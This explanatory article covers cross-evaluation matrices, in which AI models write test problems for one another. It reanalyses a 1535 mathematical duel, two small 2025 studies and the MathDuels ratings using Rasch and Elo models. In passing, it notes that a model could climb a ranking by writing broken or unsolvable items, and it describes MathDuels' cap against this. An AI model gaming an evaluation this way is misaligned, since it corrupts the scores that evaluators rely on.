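# Tests that AI models write for one another: cross-evaluation matrices and their validity

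## How one model's questions become another model's test

In a cross-evaluation, several AI models write test problems for one another, and the experimenters record how often each model solves the others' problems. Most tests of AI models, known as benchmarks, instead give every model the same set of questions, which people have written or collected. Letting the models write the questions saves a lot of expert labour, but it makes the scores hard to compare because no two models face quite the same test.

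The arrangement is much older than computers. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior, a Venetian arithmetician, challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of mathematics, to a contest. Each man wrote thirty problems for the other and left them sealed with a notary. They had forty or fifty days, and whoever solved more would win. According to History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, the stakes were honour and a tavern dinner for every unsolved problem. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems in about two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

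The thirty-to-nil score compares results on two very different lists. One of Fior's problems asked for the profit on a sapphire sold for 500 ducats, where the profit is the cube root of the capital. Another asked where a tree had broken. All thirty came down to a single type of cubic equation, x³ + px = q in modern notation, and Tartaglia had found the general rule for that type on 12 February 1535, according to Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*. That was eight days before a date fixed with the notary (accounts differ on whether the problems or the solutions were due then). Two weeks earlier, he might well have scored zero on the same list. Tartaglia's own problems were all of different kinds, by his account in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*. So one discovery accounts for Tartaglia's whole score, while Fior's reflects thirty separate failures. No third person attempted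 either list, so the result doesn't show whether Fior scored zero because he was a weak mathematician or because the problems were very hard.

### Why evaluators came back to the duel

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) both base a test of language models on this contest, mainly because ordinary benchmarks become saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and are close to the highest level yet observed. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models on each of 60 text benchmarks with the statistical error of that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The exact count is uncertain because most benchmarks moved to a different saturation band when they changed the settings of their index, though the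 ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but the evidence for this is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Mathematics tests can quickly become too easy for models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, a platform that began with competition problems. They retired those sets once GPT-5.5 reached 97% on two well-known American school competitions. They then switched to questions from new research papers, but these were also becoming too easy, so in August 2026 they had to change how they chose them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4% on the October edition of their final-answer questions.

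People can still write harder questions, but doing so is expensive. Henniger and Poesia point to the $500,000 prize pool that paid for the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in many fields. In a cross-evaluation, questions cost little and might get harder on their own, since each stronger model that enters also writes questions for the others. Both duel papers make that argument. It holds only as long as models improve at writing hard, sound problems about as fast as they improve at solving them, which the experiments have to show.

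### Building the matrix

The experimenters first choose N models. Each model then acts as an author and writes K test items, usually problems. The instructions matter a good deal, because the same models would write an easier test if given a less demanding prompt. Xu and colleagues assigned each author a field of mathematics, told it that it was competing, and had it rework its draft into something harder.

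Next the experimenters need an answer key. The model that wrote the question can supply it, another model can check it, or, for a programming problem, a computer can run the proposed answer to see whether it works. In Renaissance mathematical duels, a contender was not supposed to set a problem he could not solve himself, and disputed answers went to a public debate before judges.

Every model then answers the items as a solver, though in many designs it skips its own. At the scale of *MathDuels*, where 19 models write 30 items each, such a design produces 570 items and 10,260 attempts. The success rates go into the cross-evaluation matrix, a table with one row per author and one column per solver. Here is an invented example for three models.

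| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items by author A | (own items) | 60% | 50% |
| Items by author B | 80% | (own items) | 73% |
| Items by author C | 75% | 75% | (own items) |

The cells running from top left to bottom right, where a model would answer items it wrote itself, form the diagonal.

An ordinary benchmark has only one row, even when a model drafts the questions. At MathArena, GPT-6 Astra extracted the August questions from research papers and a person reviewed them. GPT-6 Astra also took that test, so its score is a diagonal cell. Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that biases from using a model this way matter much, because across 28 models, scores on their benchmark correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose questions come from human experts. This is good evidence about the overall ranking but weaker evidence about any single model. Because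 the models differ so much in strength, the correlation could stay that high even if one of them gained a few points on questions it had drafted.

### What can be compared with what

Each row compares solvers on the same items. If A and B both solve 75% of C's items, neither is ahead on those items, because both faced the same difficulty and the same answer key. But a row covers only what its author chose to write about, and Fior's row in the 1535 matrix contained only cubics.

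Reading down a column compares two authors facing the same solver. C solves 50% of A's items and 73% of B's, so for C, at least, A's items are harder. (They may be harder because they are deep, or because some of them are broken. The column alone does not distinguish the two.)

In the table, A solves 80% of B's items and B solves 60% of A's. The 20-point gap could mean that A is the better solver or that A writes harder items, because both the solver and the items differ between the two cells. More items per author would make the two percentages more precise, but would not separate these explanations while the experiment includes only A and B and the diagonal is empty.

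A and B do equally well on C's items, and C scores lower on A's items than on B's, so the whole twenty-point gap comes from the difficulty of the items A and B wrote. Simple averages would still be misleading. A averages 77.5% over the two sets it answered and B averages 67.5%, because B had to answer A's hard items and A did not. A model that writes hard items gets an inflated solver score because it doesn't have to answer them.

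If each model also answers its own questions, which fills in the diagonal, A and B answer the same two sets. But a model may do better on its own questions than would be expected from its ability and their difficulty. A comparison that uses the diagonal has to allow for this own-author advantage.

The difference in scores could also be due to chance. If each author wrote thirty items, scores of 80% and 60% mean 24 and 18 correct answers, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors. Most statisticians would want about two before taking such a gap seriously.

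### Log-odds and the Rasch model

Percentages have another defect, which is that the same difference in ability looks large on some items and tiny on others. The usual cure is to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The unit is the logit. A success rate of 50% is 0 logits, 60% is 0.41, 80% is 1.39 and 99% is 4.60. Going from 50% to 60% therefore adds 0.41 logits, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.50, although both are increases of ten percentage points.

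The Rasch model, which psychometricians developed for school tests and questionnaires, gives every solver an ability and every item a difficulty on this one scale and sets

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

A solver with ability 1.5 has log-odds of 1 on an item of difficulty 0.5, which is a success rate of 73%. It succeeds half the time on an item of difficulty 1.5 and about 12% of the time on one of difficulty 3.5. A second solver, one logit weaker, succeeds 27% of the time on the item of difficulty 1.5, 23 points below the first. On an item four logits easier, the two score 98% and 95%. An author of easy items would therefore report the two solvers as nearly equal, although their abilities still differ by one logit.

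The mirror cells look like this in the same terms. Assume for simplicity that all items by one author are equally hard (real ones are not, and Xu and colleagues estimate a difficulty for each item separately). Then

ability of A − difficulty of B's items = 1.39

ability of B − difficulty of A's items = 0.41

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

(ability of A − ability of B) + (difficulty of A's items − difficulty of B's items) = 0.98

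This is one equation with two unknowns. A could be the better solver by 0.98 logits, with both sets equally hard. The two could be equal as solvers, with A's items 0.98 logits harder. B could even be the better solver by half a logit, if A's items were 1.48 logits harder. All three cases produce exactly 80% and 60%, but C's results can distinguish them. If C solves 50% of A's items, the model predicts that C will solve 50% of B's items if A is the better solver, 73% if A and B are equal, and 81% if B is better. The table shows 73%, which is consistent with A and B being equal solvers.

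That inference assumes that no author's items are unusually easy or hard for C in particular, and the Rasch model builds in the same assumption. It treats each cell as the sum of a solver effect, which is how well the solver does on items in general, and an author effect, which is how hard the author's items are for solvers in general. Anything left over is an interaction. If C shared A's favourite topics, C would find A's items easier than other solvers do, and the sum would give the wrong value for that cell. The later section on statistical models covers how to estimate these quantities from a whole matrix and which of them a given design can separate.

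### Rating points

Both duel papers report their results in Elo points, the rating unit used in chess. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player who is D points ahead is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). This is the Rasch curve in a different unit, with one logit equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The rating rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2025), contain the same conversion. A player rated 1900 is 400 points above the reference value of 1500, and dividing by 173.7 gives 2.30 logits. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. The 0.98 logits between the mirror cells equal about 170 points, but the conversion does not help show how much of that gap comes from solving and how much from writing.

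Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Experimenters therefore fix one model's rating at a round number as a reference point. Xu and colleagues set theirs at 1500, and Henniger and Poesia set theirs at 1000. In *MathDuels*, the difference between a solver's rating and an item's rating gives the chance that the solver answers the item correctly, whereas in *The Token Games*, the difference between two models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other over a whole match. Ratings from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when the numbers are the same.

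### What else moves a cell

A success rate in the matrix can go up or down for reasons unrelated to the solver's ability. One author may write harder items than another. Some items may have no correct answer or several, and if every solver fails such an item, it looks the same in the table as a very hard one. The answer key may be wrong, so that solvers lose the point for answering correctly. An author may keep to a style or topic that some solvers know better than others, and that the author itself may know best. If the experimenters keep only the items that a particular model failed, that model's score on them will be too low, because the selection includes every item it failed through bad luck.

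## Two small matrices read from raw averages

Two studies from 2025 had every model answer every item, including its own, and compared the models by plain averages. With the diagonal of the matrix filled in, all solvers face the same test, so their averages are comparable. The averages for the items each model wrote are harder to interpret, and the two studies score them in opposite ways. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Calculus Problem-Solving* (Moon, 2025) gives a model credit when solvers fail the problems it wrote, while *Certamen Artificialis Intelligentia* (Coppola, Perrotta and colleagues, 2025) gives it credit when they succeed.

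### Differentiation problems from five chatbots

Moon, of SUNY Maritime College, tested ChatGPT 4o, Copilot Pro, Gemini Advanced, Claude Pro and Meta AI on differentiation, the part of calculus about how fast a function changes. The test covered thirteen types of problem, from applying a single rule to finding the cheapest way to fence off 450 square feet. For each type, Moon gave all five models the same example and asked each to write twenty more like it. Every model then answered all hundred problems, which gives a 5 × 5 × 20 array of right and wrong answers for each type.

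This worked for ten types. For the other three, which concern maxima, minima and points of inflection, the models kept writing functions whose key points were not rational numbers. Moon lowered the target to five problems per model and told the models which drafts to repair. Copilot still produced no valid inflection problem in up to ten attempts, and Meta AI produced one. The final set held 1,059 problems and yielded 5,295 answers.

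The repairs slightly favoured the models that wrote the problems. Moon had Claude revise and re-solve its inflection problems until each one had a solution, so a problem that Claude could not solve was unlikely to enter the test. Claude's score of five out of five on its own inflection problems therefore means very little. But these three types account for only 59 of the 1,059 problems.

Moon seems to have marked all the answers alone, since the notes on individual solutions are in the first person and the paper mentions no second marker. Under the stated rule, an answer counted as correct if it was mathematically equal to the expected one, whatever its form, but form may have mattered in practice. In the quotient rule example, Moon accepted ChatGPT's fraction as correct but unsimplified, then changed the prompt to ask for factoring. Moon does not say which prompt wording went with the twenty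 problems from each author.

The paper's summary table misprints three counts of correct answers in Gemini's column. It lists 187, 168 and 188, but the thirteen tables for the separate types add up to 167, 188 and 168. The percentages here come from those thirteen tables.

| Problems solved (%) | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Claude | Meta AI | All solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By ChatGPT | 92.1 | 73.4 | 78.0 | 80.4 | 52.8 | 75.3 |
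| By Copilot | 91.3 | 72.5 | 80.2 | 88.4 | 54.1 | 77.3 |
| By Gemini | 97.2 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 60.0 | 81.7 |
| By Claude | 99.1 | 78.6 | 86.0 | 91.6 | 58.6 | 82.8 |
| By Meta AI | 93.8 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 85.6 | 58.2 | 78.8 |
| All authors | 94.7 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 85.7 | 56.8 | 79.2 |

Moon ranks the solvers, from best to worst, as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. The correction keeps that order but widens Claude's lead over Gemini from 1.3 points to 3.2. The top and bottom places seem reliable, since ChatGPT comes first and Meta AI last whichever model wrote the problems.

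Claude's lead over Gemini depends on which problem types the test includes. Claude solved 23 of 100 problems on finding the intervals where a function rises or falls, while Gemini solved 70. Without that type, Claude would lead by more than eight points. All five models solved all 200 problems of two other types, differentiation from the definition and the simple chain rule. These two types make up almost a fifth of the test and bring the models' averages closer together.

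The scores are now mostly of historical interest. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found newer models approaching saturation on text-based undergraduate physics problems, so most scores in a repeat of Moon's test today might well be close to 100.

### Which author wrote the hardest problems

Claude's problems were the easiest, since solvers got 82.79% of them right, the highest success rate for any author. ChatGPT's were the hardest, at 75.3%. The ranking is the same on the ten types for which each author wrote twenty problems, so it doesn't come from the gaps in the other three. Moon wrongly concludes from the 82.79% that Claude wrote the hardest problems, and suggests that Claude may be unusually good at reasoning backwards from a wanted property to a function.

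Moon also concludes that writing hard problems and solving them are separate skills. The corrected figures are consistent with this, since the best solver wrote the hardest set and the second-best solver wrote the easiest. But five models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between the two skills.

A single difficulty figure per author also leaves out differences between topics. Solvers got 28% of Meta AI's interval problems and 94% of its advanced chain-rule problems right, compared with 68% and 56% for Claude's, so which author's problems were harder depends on the topic.

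Solvers' low average on ChatGPT's problems comes largely from the quotient rule, where they got 55% of its problems right, against 95% of Gemini's. ChatGPT solved only 11 of its own 20, but 19 or 20 of every other author's. Its functions may have needed heavy algebra, or its answers may have stopped one step short of the form that Moon expected. If the answers were the cause, part of the apparent difficulty of ChatGPT's problems would come from the marking. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

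### What counts as an error in the programming table

Coppola and colleagues, from universities in Naples, Porto, Kaunas and Szczecin, presented their work as a poster at the ISD 2025 conference in Belgrade. They had GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write twenty programming exercises per round, and all four models then solved them in Python, JavaScript and Java.

The main result is a total error rate for each pair of author and solver. It is the number of syntax errors, plus the number of programs that run but give the wrong output, divided by the number of exercises. In the paper, syntax errors include both code that does not compile and code in the wrong format. On average, syntax errors contribute about 6.0 percentage points to the total and wrong outputs 1.5, so four fifths of the error rate comes from failures to produce usable code in the required format. A model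 could therefore rank well without being especially good at working out what a program should do.

Coppola and colleagues point out that a solver's wrong output may come from an imprecise task description written by the model that set the exercise. They checked the exercises for correctness and format beforehand, but name the lack of human evaluation as the study's main limitation.

They call ChatGPT the best author and Gemini the least reliable because solvers failed on 5.9% of ChatGPT's exercises and 8.6% of Gemini's. This ranking is sensible if exercises should be clear enough for students to use. But ChatGPT's exercises may have been easier, and by Moon's standard Gemini would be the better author.

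### Splitting the table by hand

ChatGPT's error rate on its own exercises, 4.8%, is the lowest in the table. ChatGPT's exercises caused few errors for any model, and ChatGPT made fairly few errors on any model's exercises. Simple arithmetic shows how much of the low rate these two facts explain, and so how much might be an own-author advantage.

The sixteen error rates average 7.44%, the grand mean. ChatGPT's row averages 5.85%, so its author effect is −1.59 points. Its column averages 6.75%, so its solver effect is −0.69 points. Adding the three gives the predicted cell:

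7.44 − 1.59 − 0.69 = 5.16

The observed error rate of 4.8% is 0.36 points lower than predicted, and an own-author advantage could explain only this remainder. The next table gives each error rate with its remainder in brackets. A negative remainder means that the solver made fewer errors than predicted.

| Error rate (%) | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemini | Author effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
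| By ChatGPT | 4.8 (−0.36) | 5.6 (+0.04) | 7.4 (+0.11) | 5.6 (+0.21) | −1.59 |
| By DeepSeek | 6.1 (−0.51) | 6.4 (−0.61) | 10.0 (+1.26) | 6.7 (−0.14) | −0.14 |
| By Qwen | 8.9 (+1.54) | 8.3 (+0.54) | 8.3 (−1.19) | 6.7 (−0.89) | +0.61 |
| By Gemini | 7.2 (−0.66) | 8.3 (+0.04) | 9.8 (−0.19) | 8.9 (+0.81) | +1.11 |
| Solver effect | −0.69 | −0.29 | +1.44 | −0.46 | |

Qwen's result shows why the raw cell is a poor guide to own-author advantage. Qwen has the largest apparent advantage of the four, although its 8.3% on its own exercises is above the grand mean. It was the weakest solver and its exercises were harder than average, and these two effects predict 9.49%. The remainder of −1.19 is more than three times ChatGPT's. Gemini did worse on its own exercises than predicted.

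The average remainder on the diagonal can be calculated without decomposing the matrix. Each author and each solver appears there exactly once, so their effects cancel, and the average is the diagonal mean minus the grand mean, 7.10 − 7.44 = −0.34. The other twelve remainders average +0.11. On this measure, the models made about 0.45 points fewer errors on their own exercises than on each other's.

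### Could the own-author advantage be luck?

If authorship made no difference, the diagonal would be no more likely to have a low sum than any of the other 23 ways to pick four cells with one in each row and column. The diagonal cells add up to 28.4, and eight of the 24 selections, including the diagonal, add up to that or less. A diagonal this low would therefore turn up about one time in three without any own-author advantage. A table this small could hardly have given a convincing answer, because even the lowest of the 24 sums would turn up one time in 24 by chance.

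The paper does not state how many answers each cell is based on. Twelve of the sixteen rates match a whole number of failures out of 180, which would fit twenty exercises in three languages with three attempts at each. If 180 is right, an error rate of 7.4% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than any remainder in the table. One more or one fewer failure would change a cell by 0.56 points, which is more than the estimated advantage.

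With a single number in each cell, the interaction and the random error also cannot be estimated separately, as Song explains in *Two-Factor Studies with One Case per Treatment*. The remainder is a mixture of the two. Kenny describes the same problem in *Mathematics of the SRM*, for studies where the members of a group rate one another, and separates the two by measuring the same thing more than once. Coppola and colleagues could come close to this by publishing one matrix for each programming language. If Qwen did better than predicted on its own exercises in Python, Java and JavaScript, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

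Moon's larger matrix points in the same direction and is nearly as inconclusive. Moon writes that every model did best on its own problems and that ChatGPT solved 98.1% of its own. But the tables show that ChatGPT solved 197 of its own 214 problems, or 92.1%, its second-lowest rate on any author's problems. Copilot had its lowest rate on its own problems, and only Gemini and Claude did best on theirs.

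After subtracting the author and solver effects, four of the five models did better than predicted on their own problems: Gemini by 2.5 points, Claude by 2.3, Meta AI by 1.8 and ChatGPT by 1.2. Copilot did 1.9 points worse. On average, the remainders on the diagonal, where each model solves its own problems, are about 1.5 points above the others. With the three misprinted cells left in, they would average 1.4 points below, so a typing error is enough to reverse the finding. Of the 120 ways to pick one cell from every row and column, 13 have an average at least as high as the diagonal's, so a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine. This is still somewhat better evidence than the programming table provides.

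The largest gaps between actual and predicted scores in Moon's matrix occur where a model solved another model's problems. Claude did 5.5 points worse than predicted on Gemini's problems and 4.5 points better on Copilot's. The shortfall on Gemini's problems is about twelve answers, mostly on word problems. Claude solved 10 of the 20 word problems Gemini wrote and all 80 of the rest. So answers to one author's problems of one type tend to be right or wrong together, perhaps because the author reused a template that a given solver misread. The roughly 210 answers in each cell therefore carry less information than 210 independent answers would.

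Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests of this kind and found that the usual error bars are too narrow. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. When questions came in related groups, the standard adjustment for grouping did not correct the intervals on small tests. The usual formula also gives a standard error of zero when a solver gets 20 out of 20, as Claude did on four authors' word problems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for such a score.

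### Leaving out a model's own items

Many designs leave out the diagonal, where each model answers its own items, to keep any own-author advantage from affecting the scores. Plain averages then favour the model that writes the hardest items, even among equally able solvers, because that model isn't scored on them.

Suppose models A, B and C are equally able. Each model answers only the items written by the other two, and solves 50% of those written by A and 90% of those written by B or C.

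| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items by A | (own items) | 50% | 50% |
| Items by B | 90% | (own items) | 90% |
| Items by C | 90% | 90% | (own items) |
| Plain average | 90% | 70% | 70% |

A appears to be 20 points better than B and C only because it is never tested on the hard items it wrote. With the diagonal filled in, all three would average 76.7%.

For N equally able solvers and equally long item sets, the false lead of A over B is

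(success rate on B's items − success rate on A's items) / (N − 1)

which here is (90 − 50) / 2 = 20 points. Among the 19 models of *MathDuels* the same difference in difficulty would produce a false lead of only 2.2 points. The distortion is therefore worst in small matrices, where it can easily exceed the own-author advantage that the experimenters wanted to remove.

Ranking solvers by raw average also lets a model climb the ranking by writing broken items, unless the experimenters check the items first. If A's items were so broken that nobody could solve any, B's and C's averages would drop to 45% while A's stayed at 90%.

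Comparing two solvers only on items that both answered removes the false lead but discards part of the data. The Rasch model can use all the data.

In the programming table, the best solver depends on whether the diagonal is included. With it, ChatGPT is best, with 6.75% errors against Gemini's 6.98%. Without it, Gemini is best at 6.33%, and ChatGPT ties with DeepSeek at 7.40%. Part of this change is unfair to ChatGPT, because excluding the diagonal removes the easiest exercises in the study from its average and the hardest from Gemini's. Kenny notes that an empty diagonal calls for special formulas for this reason. Applied to the twelve remaining cells, these formulas put ChatGPT about half a point ahead of DeepSeek and cut Gemini's lead over ChatGPT from 1.07 points to 0.36. Gemini still leads because the exclusion removes each model's results on its own exercises, where Gemini did worse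 than predicted and ChatGPT did better. With 180 answers per cell, both ChatGPT's lead with the diagonal and Gemini's lead without it are well within chance error.

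## MathDuels: estimating ability and difficulty together

In *MathDuels* (Xu et al., April 2026), the entrants don't answer their own problems either, so the diagonal of the matrix is empty. *MathDuels* handles this by fitting a Rasch model to all the answers at once, so that each solver's rating accounts for the difficulty of the problems it faced. The same fit gives every model a second rating for how hard its own problems were. The nineteen entrants are fifteen models, four of which entered twice, at high and low reasoning effort.

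### How a problem gets into the test

Each model wrote thirty problems, five in each of six broad areas of mathematics. This quota keeps a model from filling its whole row with one speciality, as Fior did. For each problem, the model first wrote a prompt for a problem in the assigned area, then the problem itself, and then a harder version.

The other eighteen entrants answered the resulting problem. If all their answers matched the author's, the problem went straight into the test. If at least one differed, a verifier (GPT-5.4 at its high setting) compared the answers. It could drop the problem as ill-posed, or keep it and replace the author's answer.

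Kimi-K2.5, for example, wrote a problem that required counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its own answer was 199, but the right answer is 98. If the numbers are placed on a clock face, the chosen ones must be at least three places apart. There are then 1, 12, 42, 40 and 3 ways to choose none, one, two, three or four numbers, which add up to 98. Most solvers found 98, so the verifier corrected the answer key and the problem stayed in.

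The verifier dropped 11 of the 570 problems. Eighteen solvers answered each of the remaining 559, giving 10,062 answers. Some examples in the paper show successes out of nineteen, presumably because they include the model that wrote the problem. One example mentions seventeen solvers, which may come from an earlier run with fewer models.

### What the three stages add

Xu and colleagues tested the stages on the four strongest authors. When these models wrote a problem in a single step, 5.1% of the solvers' answers were wrong. Adding the self-written prompt raised the error rate to 9.5%, and the final reworking raised it to 25.0%.

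Each rate comes from 432 answers, which would fit 24 problems, each answered by 18 solvers. If that is the design, the first increase is weak evidence, because it amounts to only 19 more errors, and a single problem that every solver got wrong would account for 18 of them. The second increase is 67 errors, which would take at least four such problems, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

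Letting the solvers run code lowered the last rate only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so most of these errors were not slips in calculation. Xu and colleagues also let the models that wrote the problems run code and found no real change. Their table lists 84 errors for that condition and gives the error rate as 21.8%, but 84 out of 432 is 19.4%, so some problems may have dropped out.

The two added stages change the log-odds by about 1.8, or some 320 rating points, which is about half the 604-point gap between the best and worst authors in the main experiment. An author rating therefore describes a model under these instructions, and another prompt could easily reorder the middle of the ranking.

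### From answers to ratings

The Rasch model has 19 abilities and 559 difficulties to estimate here. Xu and colleagues choose the values that maximise a penalised likelihood. With a quadratic penalty, the usual kind, the quantity to maximise is

Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ] − (λ/2) Σ b²

The first sum runs over all the answers, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the success rate that the Rasch model predicts for that solver on that problem. This sum is larger the more likely the observed answers are under the model. The second sum runs over the problems and pulls each problem's difficulty b, measured in logits, towards zero. The number λ sets the strength of this pull.

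A model's solver rating is its estimated ability in rating points. Its author rating is the mean difficulty of the problems it wrote, on the same scale. MathDuels caps the credit a model receives for writing a problem that it then got wrong, because otherwise a model could gain by writing problems it doesn't understand. The composite rating, which determines the ranking, is the unweighted average of the solver and author ratings.

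| Entrant | Solver | Author | Composite | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 2–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 | 3–8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 1944 | 1401 | 1673 | 3–8 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 1958 | 1315 | 1637 | 3–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 1932 | 1254 | 1593 | 4–12 |
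| GPT-5.4 mini, high | 1922 | 1218 | 1570 | 4–12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1972 | 1123 | 1548 | 6–12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1925 | 1158 | 1542 | 6–13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 1797 | 1208 | 1503 | 7–14 |
| Grok 4.20, high | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 7–14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1826 | 1072 | 1449 | 10–15 |
| GLM-5 | 1781 | 1095 | 1438 | 11–15 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1622 | 1122 | 1372 | 13–18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, high | 1500 | 1169 | 1335 | 15–19 |
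| GPT-5.4 mini, low | 1568 | 1091 | 1329 | 15–19 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 1624 | 1032 | 1328 | 15–19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 16–19 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first because its problems are on average 151 points harder than GPT-5.4's, which outweighs GPT-5.4's 54-point lead as a solver. Gemini would stay ahead of GPT-5.4 with any weight on the author rating above 26%.

Each model's possible ranks come from 10,000 refits to resampled data, and its best and worst ranks are on average 5.05 places apart. Xu and colleagues describe the top two models as a clearly separate group, but GPT-5.4's interval extends down to 1798 and GPT-5.2's extends up to 1807, so second place is slightly uncertain.

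The problems themselves make the author ratings more plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a problem about counting the groups of order 2024 in which every element of odd order lies in the commutator subgroup. Eight of nineteen models solved it. The published answer, 15, is correct, because the problem reduces to a count over the five groups of order 8, which contribute 1, 5, 2, 5 and 2. Grok 4.20, the lowest-rated author, wrote an algebra problem about roots of unity that requires two textbook formulas and one multiplication, and all nineteen models solved it.

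Less technical problems were sometimes harder. GPT-5.2 wrote a paragraph-long question in algebraic topology that 17 of 19 models solved, and a two-sentence question about colouring the corners of a twelve-sided figure that only 11 solved. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trained solver can easily recognise which method the topology problem needs, but not which one the colouring problem needs.

### Are solving and writing separate skills?

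Xu and colleagues describe the two skills as partially decoupled. The correlation between the two columns of the table is 0.60. The 95% interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.83 if the nineteen entrants were independent, which they are not. The correlation rises to 0.73 without Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting, which is by far the weakest solver but an average author. Random error in the ratings also tends to lower a correlation, so the true correlation could be higher still.

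The table also allows a cleaner comparison, which Xu and colleagues could have made more of. Four models appear at both effort settings, so only the amount of reasoning differs within each pair. All four improved at both tasks when they reasoned more, gaining an average of 440 points as solvers and 219 as authors. This suggests the two skills overlap a good deal, at least in the part that depends on working through mathematics at length.

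Some models clearly depart from the pattern. Grok 4.20, for example, is the seventh-best solver but the worst author. It may be unable to write harder problems, or it may respond less well to this prompt. Results from a single prompt aren't enough to tell which.

### Problems that everyone solves

About 218 of the valid problems (39%) were solved by all eighteen models that had not written them. The Rasch model has no finite maximum-likelihood difficulty for such a problem, because lowering the difficulty always makes eighteen correct answers slightly more likely. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) describes this defect and fixes it by bounding the size of the estimates. Xu and colleagues' penalty also produces a finite estimate, but the penalty then determines its value.

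With the quadratic penalty, the estimate settles where

expected number of failures = λ × (distance of the difficulty below zero)

The left side shrinks and the right side grows as the problem gets easier. The only information from the data is that nobody failed. The table gives the results for eighteen solvers, all with an ability 2 logits above zero. Difficulties are in rating points relative to zero.

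| Strength of penalty (λ) | Solved by all 18 | Missed by one | Missed by all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −160 | −75 | +600 |
| 0.1 | −405 | −130 | +950 |
| 0.01 | −710 | −145 | +1,300 |

As the penalty weakens, the middle column settles down near the value that the data support. The outer columns never do.

This matters for the author ratings because each is an average over the author's problems. Suppose every solver gets the same 20 of one author's thirty problems right, but only the same 5 of another's. If λ drops from 1 to 0.1, these universally solved problems alone widen the gap between the two author ratings by about 120 points, with no change in the answers. About 60 of those points enter the composite, where 49 points separate first place from second. A weaker penalty would favour authors with few universally solved problems. These probably include Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its first place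 may well be safe, but the middle of the author ranking is more likely to change.

A weaker penalty also makes the ratings more sensitive to single errors. In the example, one solver's careless error raises a problem's difficulty by 85 points under the strong penalty and by 565 under the weak one. Averaged over thirty problems, this raises the author's rating by 3 and 19 points respectively. Xu and colleagues report no ratings under a different penalty, though refitting the model would take very little computation. They could also have published the share of each author's problems that at least one solver missed, which doesn't depend on the penalty.

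Tests for humans have the same problem at the top of the scale. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, reanalysed answers to a law school admission test, estimating mastery on a scale from 0% to 100%. Examinees with perfect scores were estimated at 67%, 75% or 100% mastery, depending on the estimation method.

Solver ratings are much less affected. One can compare solvers by looking at which of them solved each problem, given how many did. The problem's difficulty then cancels out of the calculation. A problem that all eighteen solved also drops out, because only one set of solvers can produce that count. The comparison therefore uses only the other 340 or so problems.

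A version of this method is standard in educational testing. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) recommends conditioning on total scores because estimating all abilities and difficulties together is inconsistent. Each new item adds another unknown difficulty, so the bias doesn't vanish as the test grows. By a common rule of thumb, eighteen solvers per problem would exaggerate the differences in ability by a factor of 18/17, or about 6%. The penalty offsets part of this. An error this small would hardly change the order of the solvers.

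Xu and colleagues propose writing more problems, which would make the solver ratings more precise but not the difficulty estimate for any one problem. If 17 of 18 equally able solvers solve a problem, the standard error of its difficulty is about one logit, or 180 points. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, make the general point that the precision of difficulty estimates depends on the number of distinct models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but adds no new respondent.

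### Equal weights and unequal influence

The composite weights the solver and author ratings equally, but differences in solving affect it more because solver ratings have a standard deviation of 248 points, compared with 162 for author ratings. If each rating's share is its own variance plus its covariance with the other, solving accounts for 63% of the composite's variance and authoring for 37%.

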